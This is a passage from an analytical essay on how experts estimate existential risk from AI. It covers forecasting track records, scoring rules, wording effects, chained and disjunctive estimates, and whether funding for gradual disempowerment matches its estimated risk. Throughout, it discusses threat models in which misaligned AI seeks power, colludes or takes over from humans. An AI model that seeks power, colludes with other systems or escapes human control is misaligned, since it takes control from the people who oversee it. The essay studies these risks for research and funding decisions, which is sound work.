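Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a funder who can't check a forecaster's reasoning can't rely on the forecaster's track record instead when the event is very rare. Suppose forecaster A puts the chance of extinction from AI at 1% and forecaster B puts it at one in a million. A has the better record on everyday questions, but she might still habitually give 1% to things that happen one time in a million. Her record would hardly show this, because such things almost never happen, and when they don't, a forecast of 1% scores nearly as well as a forecast of zero.

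They make the point more precisely with two hypothetical forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability of every event. These probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G does too, except that he reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower, so about one in a hundred of his estimates is wrong, each by less than a percentage point.

One way to compare them is to score their forecasts with the logarithmic rule, which uses the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened. F's average advantage is then at most about one ten-thousandth of a point per forecast, while luck moves individual scores by thousands of times as much. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that F would need around 100 million forecasts to have a 95% chance of scoring higher. With the Brier score, which squares the gap between forecast and outcome, F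 would need around a trillion.

The totals are so large partly because F and G forecast different sets of events, and one of them may get easier questions. If they answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 would be enough. If every question also concerned an event with a true probability below 1%, roughly 1,000 would be enough. A long contest about rare events could therefore expose someone like G, but it wouldn't show that people who are good at forecasting dam failures or plane crashes are also good at forecasting extinction from AI.

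Narayanan and Kapoor add that the logarithmic scoring rule gives forecasters a reason to make higher estimates, because anyone who gives zero to an event that then happens gets an infinite penalty. A forecaster who thinks the chance is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 1% should report the average, 0.37%, rather than the middle value, 0.1%. A funder who wants to reduce expected harm should also use the average, so reporting it isn't really a mistake. But this means a small suspicion that a risk is large can account for most of an estimate.

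The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examines 38 questions, out of the tournament's 172, whose answers are now known. The participants who did best on them held no distinctive view about long-term risks. Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress. Across four tests of AI ability, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the progress that occurred, and experts gave 24.6%. Superforecasters also gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, which it did.

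On the tournament questions resolved so far, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall, and the superforecasters did worse on AI. This weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's suggestion that anyone who had to use the tournament's estimates should prefer the superforecasters', because trained generalists often forecast better than specialists. People who underestimate how quickly AI will improve may also underestimate its dangers, though these results can't show by how much.

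### Hickman's reply and errors in both directions

Molly Hickman, one of Karger's co-authors, later worked for the forecasting website Metaculus and wrote a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. She argued that people who avoid probabilities still make claims about the future, only less clearly. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and she asked by how much.

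She imagined two people, one who puts existential risk from AI at one in a million and one who puts it at 10%. An AI-enabled cyberattack then shuts down the US power grid for a day. The first person had given such an attack a 1% chance and raises their estimate of existential risk to one in a thousand. The second had given it an 80% chance and raises theirs only to 10.2%. Their reactions show where they had disagreed, and both can learn from the attack.

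The first person's figures are inconsistent. A 1% chance of the attack, multiplied by a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe, already comes to one in 100,000, which is ten times their original estimate. This supports Hickman's position, since nobody could have found the contradiction if the person had called the risk "negligible".

Numbers don't always make people's views clearer. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%. They would call themselves optimists only if their figure were about a thousand times smaller.

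Hickman also pointed out that forecasts can be useful when there is no clear reference class. In December 2021, Metaculus users gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. They raised it to 45% by late January and 70% by 11 February, while published commentary was divided. Russia invaded on 24 February. But those forecasters received new evidence every week and learned within months whether they were right. Forecasts of shorter-term AI developments, which Narayanan and Kapoor support, can work like this, but a forecast about 2100 can't.

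Unreliable estimates may also be too low, though Narayanan and Kapoor list several reasons to expect inflated ones. People who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about existential risk may be drawn to forecasting. According to a comment on the institute's announcement, 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor find the reasons for underestimation less persuasive and set them aside, because they think people who want to restrict others' freedom should bear the burden of proof.

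Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would do some good even if the risk were negligible. One reader objected that the uncertainty also means the risk could be high, and asked whether policies should not also do some good in that case. The burden of proof matters even less to a foundation choosing between two research grants. Neither applicant wants to restrict anyone's freedom, so the foundation has no reason to look for exaggeration in one estimate and ignore possible underestimates in the other.

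### How the question changes the answer

The tournament's organizers got very different estimates of extinction risk from the public when they changed how they asked the question. The blogger titotal quotes the results in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*. In the first survey, 912 college graduates gave a median probability of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, the organizers first gave people examples of unlikely events, such as the 1 in 300,000 chance that lightning will kill someone, and then asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI, which is 600,000 times lower than 2%.

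titotal attributes this to anchoring, in which people stay close to the first number they see. The examples could have pulled answers down, but percentages could also have pulled the original ones up, because people rarely use them for anything below 1%. The follow-up changed both the examples and the form of the answer, so the results can't separate these effects. A member of the institute's staff expected experts and superforecasters to be less susceptible, since most of the experts already had a considered view. Without a similar experiment on those groups, nobody knows how much less.

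Among AI researchers, wording has had smaller effects. In a large survey by Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, the share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction ranged from 38% to 51%, depending on the question. Estimates can vary more with who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the researchers in that survey gave a median of 5% on one version of the question, while the audience at a Harvard event gave a median of about 50% on a similar one. The audience had chosen to attend an event about AI risk, and the Harvard survey added a qualification to the question.

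Even close agreement among estimates may be weak evidence that they are accurate. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) collected estimates of that risk from 241 AI models, and nine-tenths of them fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Human experts disagree far more, but developers train these models on much of the same human writing, so the models' estimates are far from independent.

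Reports sometimes misstate what a forecaster's figure means. A critic discussing the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) noticed that the institute had presented its expert panel's average answer of 23% as a probability. The question had asked what share of the panel would say that AI had progressed rapidly by 2030. Someone could be sure that 23% would say this and still give almost any probability to rapid progress itself. The institute corrected its report.

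### How chains can push an estimate down

People who know little about an event often avoid very low or very high probabilities because these seem overconfident. In an example from titotal, a man who knows nothing about supervolcanoes gives Yellowstone a 5% chance of a massive eruption in the next 50 years, which is far too high compared with the scientific estimate of about 0.007%. In a chain of steps, the same caution can make the overall estimate too low. Six steps at 70% each multiply to about 12%, even though the forecaster considered every step likely.

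*Multiple stage fallacy*, an article on the AI Alignment Forum, describes a well-known failure of this kind. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver named six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures for the remaining two implied a 25% chance of success, while prediction markets implied 75%.

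Yudkowsky describes a "multiple-stage fallacy", in which people make an outcome look too unlikely by splitting it into steps and multiplying their estimated probabilities. He blames three mistakes. People may estimate each step without considering what they would have learned from the success of the earlier ones. They may forget that the same outcome could happen by another route. And because they prefer middling probabilities, a critic can make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into more steps.

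The first mistake is to treat the steps as unrelated, as an example with two steps shows. A forecaster gives a 70% chance that developers will find it hard to build AI that doesn't seek power, and a 70% chance that somebody will deploy AI that does seek power. If the two were unrelated, the chance of both would be 70% × 70%, or 49%. But deployment is more likely if safe systems are hard to build. Perhaps it has a 90% chance in that case and only about a 23% chance otherwise, which still averages out at 70%. The chance of both is then 70% × 90%, or 63%. The difference grows over six steps. If the first step has a 70% chance and each of the others has a 90% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the total is 41%, instead of the 12% that comes from multiplying six 70% chances together.

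Yudkowsky concluded that people should avoid the method altogether. His other example of the fallacy was the programmer Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* that he had made each step conditional on the earlier ones and had looked for other routes to success without finding a plausible one. He had also wanted cryonics to work and had decided beforehand how high the estimate would have to be for him to sign up.

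Kaufman granted that it is very hard to imagine being surprised several times in a row and to adjust the later steps enough. He still defended the method because it makes people think about what has to happen, which helps them avoid overoptimistic plans. Businesses often use it to predict how many visitors to a website will buy something, and he thought it worked much better than guessing the total. But businesses have records of how many people reach each step, which forecasters of AI catastrophe lack, so the method's success in business is only weak evidence that the forecasters' chains are accurate.

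Trump's nomination is also a single case, and events with a 2% chance sometimes happen. Even *Multiple stage fallacy* accepts that Silver might have been right to give Trump a low chance at the start. Silver's figure for the last two stages is better evidence of a mistake, because it looked much too low once Trump had passed the first four.

Carlsmith avoids the obvious versions of these mistakes, since his premises are conditional and he allows a little for other routes. But readers can't tell whether he has adjusted his later premises enough. If AI systems had already caused a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, much of what he now believes about developers' competence might be wrong. His 40% estimate that the power-seeking would continue until nearly everyone lost power should reflect that.

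### How lists of routes can push an estimate up

The same preference for middling probabilities inflates an estimate when any one of several routes would be enough to produce the outcome. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes this as the reverse of Yudkowsky's multiple-stage fallacy. If ten independent routes each have a 1% chance, the chance that at least one occurs is about 10%. A forecaster who gives each route 5%, out of reluctance to go lower, gets a total of about 40%. Structural arguments are especially prone to this error because their defenders often stress how many routes lead to the same outcome.

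Surveys with long lists of risks can create a similar impression. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 risks, and they gave 18 of them more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes between 2025 and 2030. A catastrophe meant at least around a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which is far less severe than extinction. If 18 risks had exactly a 10% chance each and were independent, the chance of at least one such catastrophe would be 85%.

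The Forecasting Research Institute's panel seems far less worried. Its median expert put the chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050 at only 62%, even though that threshold is easier to meet and the event has 20 more years to happen. The two results may not contradict each other, because the surveys used different experts and one cyberattack might count under several of the 24 risks. But someone who read only the list could easily arrive at too high a total.

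### What people leave out

A list can also make people forget whatever is missing from it. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied this in *Fault Trees*, using the example of a car that fails to start. A fault tree is a diagram that divides the possible causes of a failure into branches, such as the battery or the fuel system, and then into more specific faults. Engineers use these trees to assess complicated systems. The researchers gave people different versions, with four to eight branches, and asked how often each branch would be the cause.

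People who saw a full tree attributed about 8% of failures to "all other problems" and 39% to the starting system, the ignition system and vandalism. Another group saw a tree without those three branches, so they should have put about 47% under "all other problems". They put only 14% there. Experienced mechanics were also insensitive to the missing branches.

The researchers then changed how the trees presented the same causes. The abstract of *Fault Trees* reports that adding detail had only small effects, but a branch seemed more important when it was split into two. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler later included such effects in support theory, which holds that people judge the description of an event rather than the event itself. In one of their experiments, students estimated that natural causes accounted for 58% of deaths. Other students estimated heart disease, cancer and other natural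 causes separately, and their answers added up to 73%.

"Unpacking" an event like this can also lower the estimate. Steven Sloman and colleagues found that this happened when the description named atypical examples. People judged "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease" a less likely cause of death than "disease", probably because the examples drew attention away from more common fatal diseases.

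A funder who divides AI risk into misuse, accidents, takeover and "other" may therefore give too little to gradual disempowerment, which would fall under "other". If the list instead had separate entries for the loss of economic, cultural and political influence, the same funder might give it too much, even though the evidence would be the same. The car experiment is only an analogy, because people could work out the correct share for the missing branches from the first group's answers, and nobody knows the correct share for AI catastrophes.

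### How stories can push an estimate up

Each detail that a story adds to an event should make the whole less likely, because the chance that two things both happen can't be greater than the chance that one of them does. People often judge the more detailed story to be more likely, an error that Tversky and Kahneman (1983) called the conjunction fallacy in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. They suggested that people judge how probable a description is by how well it fits their picture of the world.

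The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* describes an experiment on 115 professional analysts at a forecasting congress in July 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would suspend relations. Both groups gave low estimates, but the second group's were higher, even though its scenario included the invasion as an extra condition.

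Each group of analysts saw only one statement, so the second group may not have made a simple logical mistake. The mention of Poland could have reminded them of a plausible cause that the first group had overlooked, in which case the first group's estimate was too low. The experiment shows that a specific story raises estimates, but not which group was closer to the truth.

Another experiment is harder to explain in this way. Tversky and Kahneman asked students to choose a sequence of colors and offered them $25 if it appeared in repeated rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. About two thirds chose green, red, green, red, red, red. They could have chosen the same sequence without the first green, which would have won every time the longer one did and sometimes when it didn't. The students saw both sequences, so the longer one gave them no new information.

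The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer objected that many such errors disappear when people think in frequencies. Collins, in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, reviews the dispute and has some sympathy for this approach, but less for Gigerenzer's attempt to dismiss the original findings. The objection suggests a check for someone who has just read a story about AI. They could imagine 1,000 possible futures, count those in which companies automate their management, and then count how many of those also end with people unable to shut the companies down. It's harder to make the second number larger than the first when the second group is visibly part of the first.

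Davidson found gradual disempowerment more convincing after writing his own scenario. He may have discovered a route he had failed to imagine, in which case he was right to raise his estimate. Or the detail may have persuaded him. He could test this by changing the particulars, such as having 3 leading companies instead of 20. If the outcome still seemed plausible, his new estimate would depend less on one vivid sequence.

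### Comparing a chain with a story

Multiplying several cautious guesses and reacting to a detailed story tend to produce errors in opposite directions, so probabilities reached in these two ways are not directly comparable. Suppose a grantmaker accepts Carlsmith's 5% for takeover, which is the product of six cautious guesses. She then reads Critch's story about the production web and feels that something like it has a 20% chance of happening. She can't conclude from these two numbers that the second danger is four times as likely.

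She could find out how much this matters by using both methods for both dangers. That would mean reading a takeover story of similar length and detail, and dividing each danger into six conditional steps. With invented figures, the results might look like this:

| | Estimate after reading a story | Product of six steps |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover | 15% | 5% |
| Gradual disempowerment | 20% | 6% |

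The two dangers have about the same estimated probability within each column, so nearly all of the apparent difference between them came from the change of method. The estimates in the first column are still about three times those in the second, and the table doesn't show which are closer to the truth. If the two columns had put the dangers in different orders, she would have had no good reason to rank one as more probable.

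The comparison could also have gone wrong in the other direction. A grantmaker who had never read a story about gradual disempowerment might have left it under "other" and given it 1%. Takeover would then have seemed five times as likely, largely because the tree she was given had a separate branch for it.

Even with these errors, a chain shows which premise people disagree about, and a funder can then pay for evidence on that premise. This is a good reason to ask anyone who has only a story for a chain, but it doesn't make the 5% estimate any better founded than a new estimate of 6% made by the same method.

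## Whether funding and research are out of proportion to estimated risk

Anyone who says that funders spend too little on structural risk needs some idea of how large the risk is. Several researchers have offered figures. None is widely accepted, but funders can at least compare them with current spending and research.

### Estimates of structural risk

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett's *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021) provides an early set of figures. In August 2020 they sent questions to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, including some at Open Philanthropy, and 75 replied. The survey asked the researchers to assume that AI had led to an existential catastrophe and to estimate how likely each of several scenarios was to be the cause.

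One scenario was a takeover by a single hostile superintelligent system. Two came from Christiano's *What failure looks like*, one about systems that seek influence and a slower one about easily measured goals. The other two were deliberate misuse of AI and a war made worse by AI. Respondents could also choose "other scenarios".

The median answer for each of the five scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and the mean was between 15% and 18%. These figures are shares of the total existential risk from AI, so someone who puts that risk at 10% and assigns 15% of it to the slow scenario thinks that scenario has a 1.5% chance of happening.

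The share that counts as structural risk depends on how one sorts the scenarios. The slow story and the war are the most plausibly structural, and their means add up to at least 30%, about the same as the two takeover scenarios. But Clarke and colleagues grouped the slow story with the takeover scenarios as a worry about misaligned AI, and the median respondent gave those three a total of 50%. If the slow story belongs in that group, only the war counts as structural, with 18% at most.

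Individual answers varied far more than the averages. Every scenario received 70% or more from at least one respondent, while 89% of respondents gave at least two scenarios 10% or less. Respondents' median confidence in their answers was 2 on a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6 (as certain as people are about a fair die).

The survey also defined an AI catastrophe very broadly, as any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. One reader pointed out that this would include a nuclear war in 2050 that aligned AI could have prevented if anyone had built it. Clarke and colleagues confirmed that they meant to include such cases, but guessed that most respondents had not thought of them. They advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt".

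David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, gives a much higher figure. In August 2025 he told Rob Wiblin of the careers organization 80,000 Hours that he put the chance of "doom" by 2100 at 70–80%. Wiblin had asked him to divide his estimate between sudden and gradual loss of control, but Duvenaud gave only a total. He thinks the most likely future is partial gradual disempowerment, followed by an alignment failure or a faster takeover. His figure therefore can't be compared with Davidson's guess that gradual disempowerment is a tenth as likely as the main alternatives.

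Duvenaud's figure also depends heavily on his values. By "doom" he means a world that has lost almost everything he cares about, even if people technically survive as poor digital copies that nobody runs. He expects competition to replace humans with beings that pursue growth for its own sake, and he would count that as doom even if they were fairly interesting. When Wiblin asked him to suppose that a future full of such beings was good, his estimate fell to 5–10%, the probability he gave to one stable power locking in the wrong values, although his forecast of events had not changed. A foundation that used 70–80% as its benchmark would be adopting his moral views along with his forecast.

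More recent surveys do not isolate the gradual process either. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* (2026) reports answers from 59 people who attended a summit on existential risk. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, with answers from 5% to 95%. The question combined the two outcomes, and respondents understood disempowerment differently. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which might not make the future bad. Another would not count a future in which humanity deliberately handed power to a successor that kept many of its values as disempowerment.

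The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* estimated some structural risks separately. The table shows the average probability they gave for each risk causing a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030, both if companies and governments carried on as they were and if they made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce it.

| Risk | Carrying on as before | With practical efforts |
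|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% |
| Misalignment | About 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

These experts evidently did not consider competition and concentrated power minor problems compared with misalignment. The differences between the last three rows are too small to support a ranking, since the 95% confidence interval for power centralization alone runs from 12.1% to 24.8%. Because the study set a low threshold for a catastrophe, its figures are also weak evidence about which risks are existential.

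No single category in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* matches gradual disempowerment. The closest is "loss of human agency and autonomy", defined as the delegation of important decisions to AI in ways that might leave people disempowered. The study puts this category under human-computer interaction, next to overreliance on chatbots, and puts power centralization under social and economic harms. A figure for the whole process would have to combine several overlapping categories.

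### What researchers have counted

Kulveit and colleagues write that other scenarios have motivated most of the work on existential risk from AI, including research on keeping systems honest and rules for testing dangerous abilities. This is plausible. In *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of interviews with safety researchers, the most common account of an existential disaster was a takeover by unaligned AI, although some emphasized extreme inequality, gradual disempowerment or the collapse of institutions. But what researchers talk about in interviews may differ from what they work on.

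In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, all with authors at one of five large AI companies or six American universities. They used a language model to help identify the 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. The companies' research increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release.

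Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for words connected with risky uses and effects of AI, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. They split the credit for each paper among the institutions that had worked on it. By this count, the search found 67 of the companies' 1,527 papers (4%) and 217 of the universities' 3,578 (6%). Only 6 company papers and 16 university papers dealt with behavioural problems such as flattery and persuasion, and none covered addiction to AI systems or relationships with them.

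The 4% and 6% are shares of all the papers on generative AI, most of which have nothing to do with safety, so they don't measure the share of safety research that goes to structural risk. The search terms also describe harms from products that people already use. A paper on whether governments would neglect citizens who no longer pay taxes would probably contain none of these terms. An economist could also write it without mentioning language models, and then it might not be in the collection at all. Duvenaud's university is not among the six. The collection also ends two months after *Gradual Disempowerment* came out, which is too early to show whether the paper led to further research.

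The study is more informative about why researchers might neglect a subject. Bad medical advice and copyright violations are much easier to count than lost political influence, and people have already gone to court over some such harms, yet companies still publish little about them. Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives, because a firm that documents its product's harms may help the people suing it. They also blame a philosophy of existential risk that focuses on the model itself as the source of danger and less on how people use it.

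They infer these causes from the pattern of publications and do not test them. University researchers have less to fear from lawsuits, but only 6% of their papers covered these subjects. They also lack the companies' data on how people use AI, which may help explain the low share. A subject can receive little research even when its harms are fairly easy to measure. If structural risk is neglected, the lack of a numerical estimate may be one cause among several, or not a cause at all.

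Spending is harder to count than papers. Funders of AI risk work include the foundation Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Cooperative AI Foundation. None of the surveys and studies discussed here adds up these funders' grants by type of risk, so none can show that structural risk gets too little money.

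Anyone adding up the grants for each risk would need a rule for those that serve two purposes. For example, a project on how AI systems bargain with one another might help prevent a multipolar failure and might also help developers stop misaligned systems from colluding.

### Dividing a share of spending by a share of risk

If all grants were sorted by the risk they address, the obvious test of neglect would be to divide a risk's share of spending by its share of the total estimated risk. A result of 1 means spending is in proportion to the risk, and a result below 1 means the risk gets less than its share of the money.

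In an invented example, funders spend $100 million a year on existential risk from AI, and $4 million of it goes to the slow loss of influence in Christiano's story. Respondents to Clarke and colleagues' survey gave that story roughly 16% of the risk on average. Dividing 4% by 16% gives 0.25, so the story gets a quarter of its proportional share. Funders would have to move another $12 million to it to bring the ratio up to 1.

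Whether funding is proportionate to risk depends on whose estimate is used. A researcher who attributed 4% of the risk to the scenario would conclude that funders were spending exactly the right amount on it, while one who attributed 70% would conclude that they should spend more than 17 times as much.

The result also depends on how analysts categorize spending. Suppose that another $10 million pays for work to discourage companies and governments from racing to build AI. One analyst might count this as work on misalignment, because haste is one reason somebody might deploy a dangerous system. If a second analyst counts it as work on the slow loss of influence, total spending stays the same but the result rises from 0.25 to 0.88.

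Better data could reduce these problems, but a funder has no particular reason to want the result to equal 1. Grants are meant to reduce risk, so what matters is how much the next million dollars would reduce it. Suppose that misalignment makes up 50% of the total risk and that another million would remove one five-thousandth of the misalignment risk, lowering the total by 0.01%. If the slow story makes up 16% and another million would remove one ten-thousandth of that, the total falls by only 0.0016%. The misalignment grant reduces total risk about six times as much, even though the slow story receives only a quarter of the funding that would match its share of the risk.

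The comparison can easily favor the slow story instead. When few people have worked on a subject, the first projects may be cheap and useful. If the next million spent on the slow story removed one thousandth of its risk, total risk would fall by 0.016%, more than the misalignment grant achieves. A low share of spending is therefore a good reason to look for projects, but it doesn't show that any of them is worth funding.

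Comparing shares also can't show whether every area is underfunded. Duvenaud told Wiblin that ordinary research on loss of control was still massively underinvested in. He thought research on keeping civilization as a whole aligned with people was even more neglected relative to its importance, but said it was "just way harder to make progress on". Dividing one share by another would capture only the relative neglect, not the overall shortfall or the difficulty of making progress.

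### Wentworth on the selection of easy problems

Spending might become lopsided even if no funder preferred one problem to another. *The Field of AI Alignment*, John Wentworth's post accusing his field of searching under the streetlight, describes how this could happen.

He imagines two new researchers, Alice and Bob. Alice spends a few months working on how to get an AI system to reveal what it knows. She comes to understand why this is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to another subject. Bob works on debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge who is right. He soon has small but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. Funders can see that Bob is making progress on something, but they can't easily see whether it makes humanity safer.

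This effect could be strong. Suppose 100 people start work on an easy problem and 100 on a hard one. Each year, 80% of those still working on the easy problem produce enough results to continue, compared with 40% of those on the hard one. After three years, 51 people are still working on the easy problem and 6 on the hard one, even if nobody believes that the easy problem matters more.

Wentworth thinks two other things make the imbalance worse. Newcomers who notice the hard part of a problem but don't know how to start on it tend to switch to something easier and justify the switch afterwards. And the head of an AI company who wants to win a race will prefer whichever safety theory seems most compatible with racing. He proposes recruiting people with roughly the technical skill of someone with a physics PhD, and letting them form a community largely separate from the existing field.

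Wentworth does not try to prove in the post that most alignment researchers are working on the wrong things. He refers readers elsewhere for that argument and grants that the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones. A later reviewer wrote that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is "actually correct prioritization by tractability", and that Wentworth was mistaken about the technical background of people in a well-known training programme. The reviewer also cited another commenter's point that most work in many fields is poor, partly because of bad incentives, while a few people do good work anyway. By that account, expecting better of alignment research holds it to an unusually high standard.

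A second reviewer found the account of streetlighting insightful but disagreed that researchers always have to confront the central problem directly. The reviewer argued that people with good judgement might do great work by following their curiosity.

The disagreement is hard to settle without knowing whether results like Bob's will eventually help with problems like Alice's. If they will, funders are right to keep paying Bob, and Alice's problem may become easier in the meantime. Otherwise, the field could look productive for years without getting closer to solving problems like hers.

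Wentworth's example, which is about technical alignment, counts against the idea that missing probabilities cause neglect. Alice and Bob both work on misalignment, so Carlsmith's 5% estimate supports Alice's project as much as Bob's. Funders lose interest in Alice because she has no results to show them. If researchers leave gradual disempowerment for the same reason, a probability estimate would not bring them back, because they would still have no results to show.

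### Other explanations for low spending

If funders do spend little on structural risk, it may be because they think grants would achieve little. *Expert Survey* (2025) shows how much tractability can affect a ranking. It ranked areas of research on AI reliability and security by multiplying experts' scores for importance and tractability, each out of 5. Oversight of agents built on language models scored 4.67 for importance and 4.22 for tractability, which gives 19.7. An area that scored 5 for importance but only 2 for tractability would get 10.

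Six of the ten highest-ranked approaches involved better tests for dangerous capabilities, and forecasting AI's capabilities ranked first. But research on interactions between many AI systems also ranked highly. Kulveit and colleagues want people to study such interactions too, although at the scale of whole civilizations. Nobody had to estimate the chance of a multipolar failure for this research to rank highly, which suggests that experts will support work related to structural risk when they can see how to do it.

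In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts estimated that practical efforts would cut the chance of competition causing a catastrophe from 16.6% to 7%. This may mean they think competition is quite tractable, but the study can't separate tractability from other explanations, such as efforts already under way. The lower estimate also assumes that companies and governments make the effort. This is a particular difficulty for competition, because the pressure to compete is itself a reason they might not, and grants can't directly buy their cooperation.

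Duvenaud told Wiblin about projects that would give a funder something to support. One is a Gradual Disempowerment Index, which one of his co-authors is helping to develop. In another, Duvenaud and others are training a language model only on text written before a date such as 1930 and asking it to predict headlines from 1940. They can check the predictions against what happened, improve the method, and use it with a current model to forecast headlines from 2035. Either project could produce the visible results that Alice lacked. It is less clear how much they would reduce the danger, since people might foresee the loss of their influence and still fail to prevent it.

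The argument may also be too new to have attracted much money. Clarke and colleagues noted in 2021 that takeover by a single superintelligence had received far more scrutiny than their other scenarios, although respondents thought it about as likely. Almost all the others had become prominent only in the previous four years, so novelty was a good explanation then. It is a weaker one in 2026, seven years after Christiano published his story, though *Gradual Disempowerment*, which develops the argument much further, is less than two years old.

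There may also be too few people to fund. According to *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, attendees at the 2026 summit broadly agreed that a shortage of talent was holding back AI safety more than a shortage of money. The talent shortage could be worse for structural risk, which needs economists, historians and political scientists. Duvenaud calls himself an amateur in these subjects and hopes that experts will be provoked into doing better. He complains that most economists still do not take seriously the possibility that machines could compete with people at everything. But people train for work they expect to be paid for, so earlier funding decisions may have partly caused the shortage.

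Funders may instead think the risk is small. The 2020 survey gives some reason to doubt this, because researchers gave the slow scenario about as much weight as a sudden takeover. But a few people control most of a foundation's budget, and their views may differ from the average researcher's. If they agree with Davidson, spending little on gradual disempowerment would be consistent with their beliefs.

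A funder's records could help separate these explanations. Suppose that a foundation received 200 applications about misalignment and funded 40, and received 5 about gradual disempowerment and funded 1. It accepted a fifth of each, so the difference in spending came from the number of applications. If it had received 100 applications about gradual disempowerment and still funded only 1, a lack of applications could not explain the difference. The foundation might have doubted the risk, the quality of the projects or their chances of success, and someone would have to read its comments on the applications to find out which.

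### The reasons people give

None of the sources discussed here includes a funder's own explanation for spending little on structural risk. The closest evidence comes from the 2026 summit, where people who lead or influence organizations in the field said where they wanted more or less money and effort to go. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports their answers on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more).

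The most popular choice for more resources was work on AI-enabled takeover by humans, such as a permanent authoritarian state. It averaged +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more resources for it. Takeover by misaligned AI averaged −0.14, mainly because people who expected AI to take longer to match human workers wanted to spend less on this risk. When respondents chose up to three kinds of work that needed significantly more resources, only 15% picked technical safety research. Advocacy and policy were among the favourites.

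If people favoured risks with numerical estimates, we would expect misaligned AI to do better than this. But respondents were saying how they would change the current allocation, so they may have been correcting an earlier bias towards misalignment. The risk they favoured most, a dictator using AI to seize power, also differs from gradual disempowerment in that it is easy to picture and people have an obvious reason to resist it.

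One respondent gave AI-enabled human takeover a higher priority partly because it was "potentially more legible to politicians and the public". This is direct evidence that legibility can affect priorities, but the respondent meant that people would understand the danger, not that its probability had been estimated. Another wanted to spend less on AI-enabled bioterrorism because national security agencies would probably deal with it. A third had concentrated on the problems that seemed most neglected. In the comments published with these results, no respondent gives the lack of a probability estimate as a reason to spend less on something.

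The group was a skewed sample. One critic said the organizers had chosen people partly for sharing a particular set of views and had encouraged them to read essays arguing for more work on human takeover. The critic guessed that those invited represented about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety. Another commenter named several groups with different outlooks, including one that studies multi-agent and political risks. An organizer agreed that the event selected for certain views but thought many people had answered before reading the essays.

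The question was also ambiguous. Some people may have imagined a larger budget and asked for more of everything, while others may have assumed a fixed budget and felt they had to cut something. An average as close to zero as −0.14 could easily come from a mix of the two.

Application forms and reviewers' notes would be better evidence than a survey. If a foundation asks every applicant how much a project would reduce the probability of catastrophe, someone who studies gradual disempowerment has to make up a number or leave the answer blank, and reviewers may mark the application down either way. If the foundation asks only about importance and tractability, the missing probability should matter much less, and the applicant would do better to explain what the project could achieve.

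## How policy treats risks that have no number

None of the main rules for advanced AI requires a numerical probability of catastrophe, so they don't disadvantage unquantified risks the way an application form can, by asking for a figure that nobody can supply. But most of the duties they impose depend on tests of what a model can do. They still tend to leave out structural risk, because testing one model can't show whether people are losing influence over their institutions.

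### The EU's Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of the most powerful general-purpose models. According to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, this currently means models whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The duty therefore depends on how much computation training took, regardless of the estimated probability of harm.

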